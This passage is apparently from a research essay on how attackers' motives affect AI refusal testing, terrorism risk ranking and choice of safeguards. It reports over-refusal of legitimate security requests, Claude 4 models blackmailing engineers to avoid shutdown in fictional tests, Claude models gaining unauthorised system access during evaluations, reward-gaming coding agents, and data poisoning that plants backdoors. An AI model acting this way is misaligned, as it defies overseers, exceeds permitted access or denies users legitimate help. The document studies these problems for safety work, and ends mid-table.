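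Many of the 19 entries are not ultimate goals in any ordinary sense. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

| What the entry describes | Entries |
|---|---|
| A result that someone might want | Sabotage; privacy violations; model theft; availability abuse; harmful or misleading content; surveillance; system misuse |
| A means, or a type of weakness | Goal hijacking; jailbreak; impersonation; communication compromise; persistence; feedback loop manipulation; supply chain compromise; adversarial evasion; abuse of tools and integrations; privilege compromise; sensor attacks; risks from combining text, images and sound |

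Few people break into a supply chain for its own sake. None of the entries is a motive such as debt, belief or revenge, so all three hospital attackers would probably be listed under the same objective. That needn't matter for choosing tests, because the same availability exercise can cover all three. An entry like "jailbreak" is less useful for choosing tests because it doesn't specify what the attacker would do after getting past the safeguards. Chang and colleagues explain how to use the list but don't compare teams that have it with teams that don't.

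### Changing the purpose and keeping the task

Models respond to harmful purposes. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) ran recent models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents with harmless counterparts. Most models refused almost none of the harmless tasks, while refusal rates on the harmful ones ranged from 35.2% to 94.3%. But the harmful and harmless tasks also differ in what the agent must do, so purpose explains only part of the gap.

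For a cleaner comparison, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of requests. Each set has a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, with the subject and level of detail kept as similar as possible. They gave these to 20 models and counted how often a model answered all three versions safely, which can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose two models each answer two-thirds of requests safely. If one fails all three versions of every third task, it still handles 67% of the sets safely, but if the other fails only the ambiguous version of every task, it handles none of the sets safely. In the study, GPT-5.4 and a small Llama model had similar averages, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often.

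Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues tried each ambiguous request in five phrasings with the same meaning. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, some answers were safe and some weren't, although the purpose hadn't changed. Anyone who adds a purpose to a request and gets a different answer therefore has to rule out that rewording alone caused the change.

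Irrelevant text can also change how often models refuse. When Yildirim put a short, bland description of the user's job and hobbies before each task, models generally refused more often, even when the task was harmless. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on harmless tasks fell from 59.5% to 50.7%. A proper test of stated purpose therefore needs a comparison version in which the purpose is replaced by text of about the same length that gives no reason for the request.

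A model can also identify a harmful purpose and help anyway. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that work with images and sound as well as text, and asked them separately about the harm in each request. The models refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they identified and 24.4% of the others. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that apparent intent affects refusals. When researchers changed a model's internal estimate of the user's intent from hostile to benign, the model refused the same request less often. It still refused most of the time, so the estimate is only one influence.

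### When a good reason backfires

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused legitimate requests more often when users explained themselves. It examined 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role and 11.6% of the rest.

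To check whether students mentioned their role mainly when a request sounded dangerous, the researchers reworded the requests without the mention, and the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. This distrust is reasonable up to a point, since a model usually can't verify who is typing, but it means a truthful explanation may count against the person who gives it.

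These figures depend on fewer cases than the total suggests. The published rates imply that only about 140 requests mentioned authorisation, so the drop after rewording amounts to roughly eleven requests. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for requests that both mentioned authorisation and used typical attack vocabulary, seems to come from about ten requests.

Context had the opposite effect in *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tested models that take spoken requests. Written descriptions of the background made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful. The two studies used different models and different kinds of context, so the contrast is hard to interpret. A description of the situation may work better than a claim to have permission, but nobody has compared the two on the same requests.

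A model could also ask users why they are making a request. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, users complained that refusals treated them as dangerous when they were looking for help. Professionals pointed out that a clinician would first find out why the person was making the request. Asking would help honest users more than it would hinder attackers, who could lie.

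### OpenAI's case for judging the answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should rely less on guesses about the user's intent. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. An attacker could defeat this by sounding neutral. For example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical information but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. Since the information would be equally dangerous in both cases, the paper proposes limiting what the answer contains. This proposal applies the argument for safeguards that work against every motive to individual replies.

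The training method, which they call safe-completion, gives each answer a reward of

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A complete and dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, and would earn nothing. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 would earn 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details, or a refusal that suggests a safe alternative, might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and would earn 0.6. The model thus learns to give as much help as it safely can.

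OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. It was also more helpful. On malicious requests, it scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers to 2,000 requests safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

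The improvement was larger between two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Safety rose by nine percentage points on ambiguous requests and ten on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable in many other ways, so the change in safety training can't account for all of the improvement.

Safe answers are hard to identify. Uppaal and colleagues found that when models responded to ambiguous requests in general terms, without step-by-step instructions, a language model judge still rated 58% of the answers unsafe. An overview can reveal a weak point even if it leaves out the procedure. When models helped with a safer task instead, the judge rated 19% of the answers unsafe. Models may have done this mostly where a safer task was easy to find, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. The judge's ratings of harm also matched human ratings less well for ambiguous requests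 than for clear ones.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that follows OpenAI in this direction. The paper proposes a compromise that keeps the refusal but makes it more informative.

### Harm that depends on purpose alone

Some answers are harmful only because of what the user means to do. For example, a new colleague might need to know when a hospital's night-shift technicians take their breaks, but so might a dismissed employee who wants to get into the server room. A rule based only on the content of the answer can't help one without helping the other. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) includes such cases in conversations where the user first states a harmful or protective purpose, then asks much the same ordinary questions in either case. The model should answer them when the purpose is protective but not when it is harmful.

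OpenAI's policy makes an exception for users who clearly state an intention to cause harm. The model should refuse them even if the information is general enough that it would normally be allowed. OpenAI therefore still considers purpose, but no longer relies on guesses about it where the content of the answer can decide the matter. The exception stops the employee only if he announces his plan, and an attacker who has been refused once can start a new conversation and leave the purpose out. Limiting the answer still works against him if the information is dangerous in itself, but neither approach stops him from learning about the technicians' breaks.

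### Biology and other severe risks

The evidence is thinnest for requests related to biological risk, where the harm could be greatest. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 such requests. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point. Among the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, 14.7% could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These results support judging the answer, but they don't show how a model would respond if the same request came with a different stated purpose.

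Nor do three biology benchmarks published in 2026, because each varies something else:

- Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, kept the task the same and changed the protein it concerned, from harmless human proteins to those of dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates for identical requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.
- Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, compared legitimate research tasks with tasks that hid a hazard in attached data. Most of the 16 set-ups refused the legitimate tasks more often, apparently because those contained more alarming words.
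- Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted 542 expert-written requests by how dangerous the information would be. They labelled each with the presumed skill of the person asking, as low, medium or high, but not with a motive.

Weidener and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of context. They gave five models a sample of 36 requests under several versions of the standing instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. However, the instructions described the assistant's role, not why the user wanted the information.

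In many cases, a request is blocked before the model processes the user's stated purpose. Wintermute and colleagues found that most refusals came from separate filters run by the companies, which can block a request before it reaches the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. A study of stated purpose in biology would have to record whether the filter or the model refused each request. It would also need to test the same request with a harmful purpose, a legitimate purpose, no purpose, and neutral text of the same length.

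## Whether attackers' goals change which threats rank first

An attacker's purpose may matter most before any testing starts, when planners decide which threats to deal with first. Planners who rank terrorist threats usually start from the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 articles and reports and finds that the field mostly defines terrorism risk by these three terms. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, state the formula more exactly:

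Risk = P(*A*) × P(*S* | *A*) × *C*.

Threat, P(*A*), is the probability that someone attempts an attack with a given weapon and target. Vulnerability, P(*S* | *A*), is the probability that the attack succeeds if attempted. Consequence, *C*, is the loss if it succeeds. The product of the three is the expected loss from that attack.

Motive enters mainly through P(*A*) rather than as a separate term, because it affects whether a person attacks and which attack they choose. Ezell and colleagues write that estimating P(*A*) requires knowledge of terrorists' motivations, intent and capabilities, and that most analysts find it the hardest of the three terms to estimate.

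### Two attacks

Suppose planners expect one attack, which could take either of two forms. Attack A succeeds 10% of the time and kills 10,000 people when it does. Attack B succeeds 60% of the time and kills 200. An attempt at A therefore kills 1,000 people on average, and an attempt at B kills 120. If attackers are equally likely to try either, A accounts for 500 expected deaths and B for 60, so A ranks first.

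Now suppose that attackers who want mass death choose A, and that those who want money choose B because nobody would pay them for A. If *m* is the share who want mass death, A ranks first when

1,000 × *m* > 120 × (1 − *m*), or *m* > 120 / 1,120 ≈ 10.7%.

| Share who want mass death | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 96 |
| 10.7% | 107 | 107 |
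| 5% | 50 | 114 |
| 1% | 10 | 119 |

The two attacks' chances of success and death tolls stay the same in every row, so the change in the attackers' motives is enough to reverse the ranking.

"Wants mass death" is still a loose description. An attacker who wants to maximize the expected number of deaths should prefer A, but one who has a single chance and dreads failure might prefer B, which is six times as likely to work.

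### What happens when planners block one attack

Suppose that half of the attackers want mass death and that a new safeguard makes A impossible. Planners who treat the probabilities as fixed will expect deaths to fall from 560 to 60. But if the people who would have tried A switch to B, expected deaths fall only to 120. The safeguard is still well worth having, but B is now twice the risk it was, even though neither B itself nor the defenses against it have changed.

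A weaker safeguard on A might not make any attackers switch to B. An attacker who wants the most deaths should stay with A until its chance of success falls below 1.2%, because 1.2% of 10,000 deaths is 120, the number expected from B. Blocking B instead won't make attackers who want money turn to A, because A isn't profitable. They will look for another profitable crime or give up.

If planners can block only one attack, the best choice depends partly on whether attackers would switch to the other. Blocking A leaves 120 expected deaths, because everyone turns to B. Blocking B leaves 1,000 × *m*, if the money-seekers give up. Blocking A is therefore better only when *m* exceeds 12%. When *m* is between 10.7% and 12%, A is the greater risk, but blocking B saves more lives. This range is narrow here but could be much wider with other numbers.

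### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security ran into this problem when it ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, in its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006. Its computer model followed an attack through 17 stages, from the decision to attack to the moment someone detects the release. At each stage the model selected an outcome at random, using probabilities that experts had supplied, even when the outcome was a terrorist's own decision, such as which biological agent to use.

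A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this method in 2008. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the committee's review, points out that if scientists learned that a biological agent was far more or less effective than they had thought, terrorists in the model would be as likely to choose it as before. The committee wanted the probabilities of terrorists' choices to be "outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". In other words, analysts should state what the terrorists want and work out from that what they would do.

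The committee also objected that the department reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, so the figures added up to 1. If better alarms and quarantines cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the figures would change. Planners can use such figures to rank the agents, but not to judge whether the top one deserves the money.

Five members of the committee argue by analogy in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that experts using this method before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the deaths would have produced a very small number, so the risk would have looked insignificant. The analogy is less convincing than the committee's main criticism. The number would have been small partly because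 the scenario was so specific, and planners can correct for that by adding up the risks of similar scenarios, without modelling attackers' objectives.

### Models in which attackers pursue their own objectives

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several replacements that the committee proposed. The simplest keeps most of the existing event tree but assumes that the terrorist, at each decision, takes the branch with the most expected damage. In another, the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack still available, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. A third applies game theory. The committee also recommended red teams who know the enemy's culture and beliefs. It thought these exercises could reveal vulnerabilities but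 not settle how to divide a budget.

These models assume that the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise, so nobody has to find out what the attacker's objective actually is. The committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support and conceded that other terrorists "may have different priorities". It reasoned that if they do, the defender can only do better than the model predicts.

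That is true of any one defence, but it doesn't make the chosen defence the best one. In the two-attack example, a planner who assumes the worst will block A, and can promise that expected deaths won't exceed 120. But if only 5% of attackers want mass death, blocking B would have left 50 expected deaths, 70 fewer than blocking A.

Other researchers try to avoid choosing a single motive. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) divide a defence budget for a defender who doesn't know exactly what the attackers value. Rios and Rios Insua take a related approach in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, where the defender works out what an intelligent opponent will probably do and plans accordingly. Both approaches require someone to say which preferences are plausible, a judgment that the worst-case models don't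 need.

Gregory Parnell and two colleagues at West Point later compared a model of this family with the standard method. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions like natural hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk". The team still saw a role for the standard method in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the likely damage. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied a range of methods to screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found that estimating attackers' choices directly is a complex task for experts, especially as attackers adapt, and that the adversary models show explicitly how risk shifts as a result.

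### Whether experts can estimate the probability of an attack

Ezell and colleagues defended the standard method. They argued that a probability always expresses a degree of belief, and that intelligence analysts already form beliefs about what terrorists will do. Putting numbers on those beliefs prevents misunderstandings. For example, a 1951 American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of the people who wrote it meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but officials at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the others who had worked on the estimate what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

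They agree that planners must revise the probabilities after adding a defence, but point out that it is hard to tell whether terrorists have noticed the defence or changed their plans because of it. This is a fair objection to models that assume the attacker sees everything.

The risk analyst Tony Cox had already criticized the formula itself in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He argued, among other things, that it ignores correlations between its terms, that its scores don't show how best to divide a budget, and that the terms are ambiguous. Of these problems, the correlations matter most for ranking. Suppose an attack on one hospital would succeed 50% of the time on any night. At a second hospital, an attack would succeed 80% of the time on the half of nights when it is short-staffed, and 10% of the time on the rest. The second hospital's average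 is 45%, so it looks slightly safer. But attackers who can wait will choose a short-staffed night, when it is much more vulnerable than the first.

Strictly, the formula allows for this, because P(*S* | *A*) is the chance of success on the nights when attackers attack. Problems arise when one group of experts estimates vulnerability without asking another group how attackers choose when to attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a similar point about patience, treating it as part of the attacker's decision rule. Patience surely depends partly on motive. An attacker with gambling debts due on Friday can't wait for the best night, while one with a grudge may wait for years.

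Brown and Cox also show that a ranking can become wrong because the attacker learns it. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker always picks the middle one, the attacks ranked highest have no chance of happening. In their 2011 reply to Ezell, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, they add that analysts cannot account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. Both arguments also apply to the adversary models, which can go wrong if they are built on wrong assumptions about what the attacker has learned.

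### A case in which the best defence changes

Brown and Cox give an example that can represent attacks on two ports. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds, and has a 30% chance of success at the northern port and 60% at the southern. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

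The southern port seems the obvious one to protect. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the southern port would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he goes ahead, and a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case he tries the northern port instead. The two defences would save, on average:

- southern port only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives
- both ports: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

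Protecting both is now better because what the attacker can learn has changed. His motive is the same, so the example shows that planners need to consider more than motive.

The same figures also show that the best defence can depend on motive alone, even when the attackers are all terrorists planning the same attacks with the same skills. Suppose the attacker does no research but can see the defences. If he still cares only about success, he attacks the southern port, and expected deaths are 60,000 if the defender protects that port heavily and 120,000 if the defender protects both. If he wants to kill as many people as possible and the south is heavily protected, he attacks the northern port and kills 300,000 people on average. Protecting both ports reduces that to 120,000.

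### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

AI developers mostly rank threats by what a model can do, so they seldom estimate how many people would attempt an attack. The risk-management organisation SaferAI tried to include this in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which multiplies four quantities:

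annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The first two take the place of threat in the older formula. Historical data provide a baseline without AI, and experts, or language models simulating experts, estimate how each quantity changes as AI scores higher on two hacking benchmarks.

The team began with five features of an attack: the attacker, the target, the method (or "vector"), the intent and the strength of the target's defences. It dropped the last two, reasoning that the target determines the defences and that intent "can be determined from the actor and vector". It then combined attackers, targets and methods, favoured combinations that had been common in the past, and removed near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations and those in which AI would help little.

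The table lists the scenarios that remained. Attackers range from level 1, hobbyists, to level 5, the most capable states. The last column is what a reader might infer about intent from the rest of the row:

| Method | Level | Target | Probable intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | 1 | Financially attractive | Money |
| Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | 2 | Financially attractive | Money |
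| Phishing and password-stealing software | 2 | Financially attractive | Money |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Financially attractive | Extortion, protest or rivalry |
| Ransomware (two scenarios, for small and large firms) | 3 | Financially attractive | Money |
| Sabotage of industrial controls (two scenarios, for small and large facilities) | 4 | Critical infrastructure | Disruption, for unclear reasons |
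| Shape-changing malware and data theft | 5 | Of interest to states | Espionage |

The shortcut works for most of these, partly because the team had already used intent to sort the targets. The groups reflect "the intent of threat actors" along with other similarities, and one is called "financially attractive". The shortcut works less well for flooding and sabotage. It would also fail in the hospital scenario. Murray and colleagues count healthcare as financially attractive, so a reader would conclude that anyone who encrypted the records wanted a ransom. But the opponents of animal research might refuse to restore them at any price, so the damage could be much greater.

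Leaving out intent does little harm to the baseline, because past figures for attackers and attempts already reflect the motives people had. It matters more for the forecast, because if AI makes sabotage easier, the new attackers may want different things from the people who could manage it before. The experts' estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied far more than their estimates of how it would change the probability of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, of these quantities, the numbers of attackers and attempts depend most directly on what people want.

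The selection also favours familiar motives. Preferring attacks that have been common tends to exclude rare ones, and measuring all harm in dollars suits crimes for money better than attacks meant to kill. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the estimates are better read as a trial of the method than as a ranking.

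### What past attacks reveal about motives

To use the 11% threshold, planners would need to know how many real attackers want mass death. Incident records often don't help, because they describe methods rather than goals. Murray and colleagues started their list of methods from work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) on real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which used data from Google's threat-intelligence staff and its security firm Mandiant. The seven categories, such as phishing, malware and denial of service, don't show whether an attacker is a thief or a spy.

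It is hard to tell whether attackers' goals change which biological threats rank first, because there have been so few biological attacks. *Prioritizing Risks and Uncertainties from Intentional Release of Selected Category A Pathogens* lists three in recent decades. In 1984 attackers trying to influence an election put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and 750 people fell ill. Between 1990 and 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo and infected nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The attackers who wanted to win an election made far more people ill than a sect that had spent years trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

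If Aum is the only one of the three attackers that wanted mass death, the observed share is a third. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%, so the true share could be above or below the 10.7% threshold. Even if none of the past attackers had wanted mass death, planners would need at least 27 cases to be 95% confident that the share was below the threshold. That calculation optimistically treats the cases as a random sample of future attackers.

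Selection effects make larger datasets misleading too. Extortionists have to announce themselves to be paid, while spies try to stay unnoticed, so records of known attacks tend to overrepresent extortionists. Failed attacks also tend to go unrecorded. Suppose that 11% of attackers in the two-attack example try A and 89% try B. Out of 1,000 attempts, A succeeds 11 times and B 534 times. Anyone who studied only the successes would put the share of attackers who want mass death at 2% rather than 11%, and would rank B first even though A is slightly more dangerous.

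### Rare but severe threats

A planner might reply that the threshold doesn't matter, because a threat that could kill 10,000 people deserves priority even if nearly all attackers want money. This reply depends on a view about how to count losses, not on the claim that someone will always be willing. According to an account of quantitative risk analysis published by the Hoover Institution, average losses alone are not enough to guide a risk-averse decision-maker. Ten thousand deaths at once might overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government, while fifty separate attacks with 200 deaths each would not.

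The formula can include this reply. If planners give each death from A twice the weight of a death from B, the share of attackers who must want mass death for A to rank first falls from 10.7% to 5.7%. With ten times the weight, it falls to 1.2%. Motive matters less as the weight grows, but no finite weight makes it irrelevant. If one attacker in a thousand wanted mass death, planners would have to give each death from A about 120 times the weight of a death from B to rank A first.

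*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* argues that American officials have in practice ignored such calculations and shown "probability neglect", which includes concentrating on worst cases and exaggerating what terrorists can do. Extra domestic security spending in the decade after September 2001 came to more than a trillion dollars. The paper estimates that, to justify their cost, the security measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day.

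That criticism is strongest against spending whose supporters never state a probability. A planner who ranks A first and says how much extra weight its deaths receive has not neglected probability. Such extra weight is easiest to justify when the loss would be permanent, because no number of prevented thefts can make up for a catastrophe from which a society doesn't recover. For attacks on the scale of A and B, which a country would survive, planners still need at least a rough idea of what attackers want.

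## How the choice of safeguard depends on the motive

Once planners have ranked the threats, they have to decide what to do about them. A safeguard can take away the capability to cause harm, remove the opportunity, reduce what the harming agent expects to gain, or change its reason for acting. The hospital network could use any of these:

| What the safeguard acts on | Against human attackers | Against the hospitals' own AI agent | Does it need a known motive? |
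|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI models refuse to look for flaws in login software | Administrators use a less capable model | Hardly |
| Opportunity | Backups that nobody can reach over the network | A technician must approve any change to the backups | Only to work out who already has access |
| Expected gain | A ban on ransom payments | Scoring that gives no credit for savings that interrupt care | Yes |
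| Reason for acting | A fair hearing for the dismissed employee | Retraining | Yes, in some detail |

Offline backups protect the records from all three human attackers, while a ban on ransom payments deters only the pair who want money. In purely financial terms, their attack is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > *c* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the hospitals pay, *G* is the payment, *c* is the chance that the police catch the pair, and *L* is what they would give to avoid prison. Suppose that they have a 25% chance of getting $4 million, a 10% chance of arrest, and a dread of prison worth $5 million to them. They expect to gain $1 million and lose $500,000, so they attack. A ban that cuts the chance of payment to 10% reduces the expected gain to $400,000, and the attack is no longer worth it. Better policing would also work if it raised the chance of arrest above 20%.

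The ban does not discourage the opponents of animal research, who never wanted a payment. More arrests might not discourage them either, since a public trial would give them an audience. The dismissed employee may be too angry to weigh the gains against the risks.

### Whom deterrence can reach

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists what different attackers want alongside what they would suffer if caught. These attackers are people or AI systems that secretly tamper with an AI model to make it perform worse or serve them. For example, a foreign intelligence service might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a coding model write insecure software whenever it recognises an American project.

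| Attacker | Motivation | Consequences if caught | Likelihood of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions | Highest of the four |
| Insider | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign state, personal grievance | Criminal prosecution | Moderate |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged in training | Retraining, modification or decommissioning | Low now, but perhaps not for long |
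| Terrorist group | Political agenda, military advantage | Military retaliation, criminal prosecution | Moderate |

A penalty deters only people who expect it and want to avoid it. States want to avoid sanctions, but they will expect them only if the victim can prove who was responsible. Insiders generally fear prison, but executives can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, so they may not expect to be caught. The law is also uncertain, since Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether the main American statute on computer fraud covers employees who tamper with a model they are allowed to use.

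A terrorist group that holds territory can lose it to retaliation, so threats may influence the group more than they would someone who expects to die in the attack.

Deterrence fits misaligned AI systems poorly. A self-preserving system wants to avoid the consequences in the table, so threatening it with them gives it a reason to hide misconduct as well as a reason to behave. A system that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if its developer retires it tomorrow. A system that has misunderstood its instructions doesn't know it is doing anything wrong.

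Banerjee and Aarne use motive most directly when deciding which attackers to leave out. They don't treat criminals who want money as a leading threat, because ransomware and the theft of model weights pay better for less effort. In the one exception they consider, someone buys shares, makes a model that hedge funds rely on favour those shares, and profits when the price rises. They judge this too complicated and unpredictable to be attractive, though it would become more attractive if models directed more trading.

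The four defences they recommend, however, mostly don't depend on motives. Developers should secure the computers they use to build models, check the training data, examine the finished model, and restrict and monitor what it does in use. The last defence, known as AI control, assumes that a model might be compromised and doesn't require knowing who compromised it.

Knowing what an attacker wants can still make a defence more effective. Anthropic researchers found that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens (short pieces of text), were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If the same amount works on larger models, an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would need to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that Banerjee and Aarne suppose a very large model might need.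 Searching that much text for anything harmful is nearly hopeless. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to look for data that teaches one particular behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Defenders can list such behaviours by asking what each attacker would want the model to do.

### When protection from one attacker helps another

Some safeguards against one misuser of AI make another more dangerous. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a world in which small groups can build terrible weapons with AI and governments need extensive surveillance to stop them. But that surveillance could expand beyond its original purpose and help a government control its own population permanently. Martin concludes that many misuse risks call for "seemingly contradictory approaches".

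Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) gives a similar example about biological weapons. Someone who worries about terrorists will probably want developers to keep the weights of capable models private. But military programmes have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state that wants one will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Someone who worries mainly about states might therefore prefer publication, so that everyone else can use the models for defence.

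The two conclusions conflict only if publication helps defenders substantially, because otherwise there is no reason to publish in either case. If it does help them substantially, planners have to compare the deaths that better defences would prevent with the deaths that newly equipped terrorists would cause. To do that, they need estimates of how many people in each group want to use such weapons.

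The same conflict can arise inside one company. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filtering of training data among separate teams, so that no disloyal employee understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few people who see all of it. This reduces the risk from junior staff but may increase the risk from executives. A company could limit that risk by requiring two senior people from different departments to approve each change, although that would slow the work further.

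The word "seemingly" is therefore important in Martin's conclusion. Surveillance with strict legal limits might stop terrorists without giving a government unlimited power. But if the scenario mentioned only terrorists, there would be no apparent reason to add those limits.

### Matching the remedy to an AI's motive

For an AI system, developers first have to find out why it misbehaved, for instance by changing one feature of the situation at a time. The main diagnoses call for different remedies, and a remedy chosen for the wrong one can waste effort or make matters worse:

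| Diagnosis | Remedy | What may happen if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about instructions | Clearer instructions | A system that already understood learns more precisely what to hide |
| Pursuit of a high score | Scoring that rewards the intended result | A confused system goes on misreading its orders |
| An unwanted goal | Changed training | If faulty scoring caused the behaviour, further training on the same scores may bring it back |

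Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown in every run once its instructions gave shutdown priority, so clearer instructions were enough in that case. They would be a poor remedy for a coding agent that earns reward by passing faulty tests, because the agent may already know what its developers want. The developers would do better to correct the tests.

Real incidents can have several causes at once. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Days later, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

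Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the set-up would have prevented the first three incidents, whatever the models' reasons were. It would not have prevented the harm in the UK AISI case, because the opportunity was part of the test. Anthropic could have prevented that harm only by changing how the model used its access, which required some idea of why the model behaved as it did.

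### Teaching reasons instead of examples

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one such change in training. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the models to fall back on what they had learned from ordinary text.

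The researchers favour the explanation that safety training left a gap. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any tasks in which the model used software tools. The researchers think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the model was playing a character.

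The evidence against the other explanations is less conclusive. If training were the cause, misbehaviour should have risen during a later stage of training, but it fell. However, that experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it could not reveal a side effect of training for other skills.

To find a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took a harmful action in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

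| Added training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
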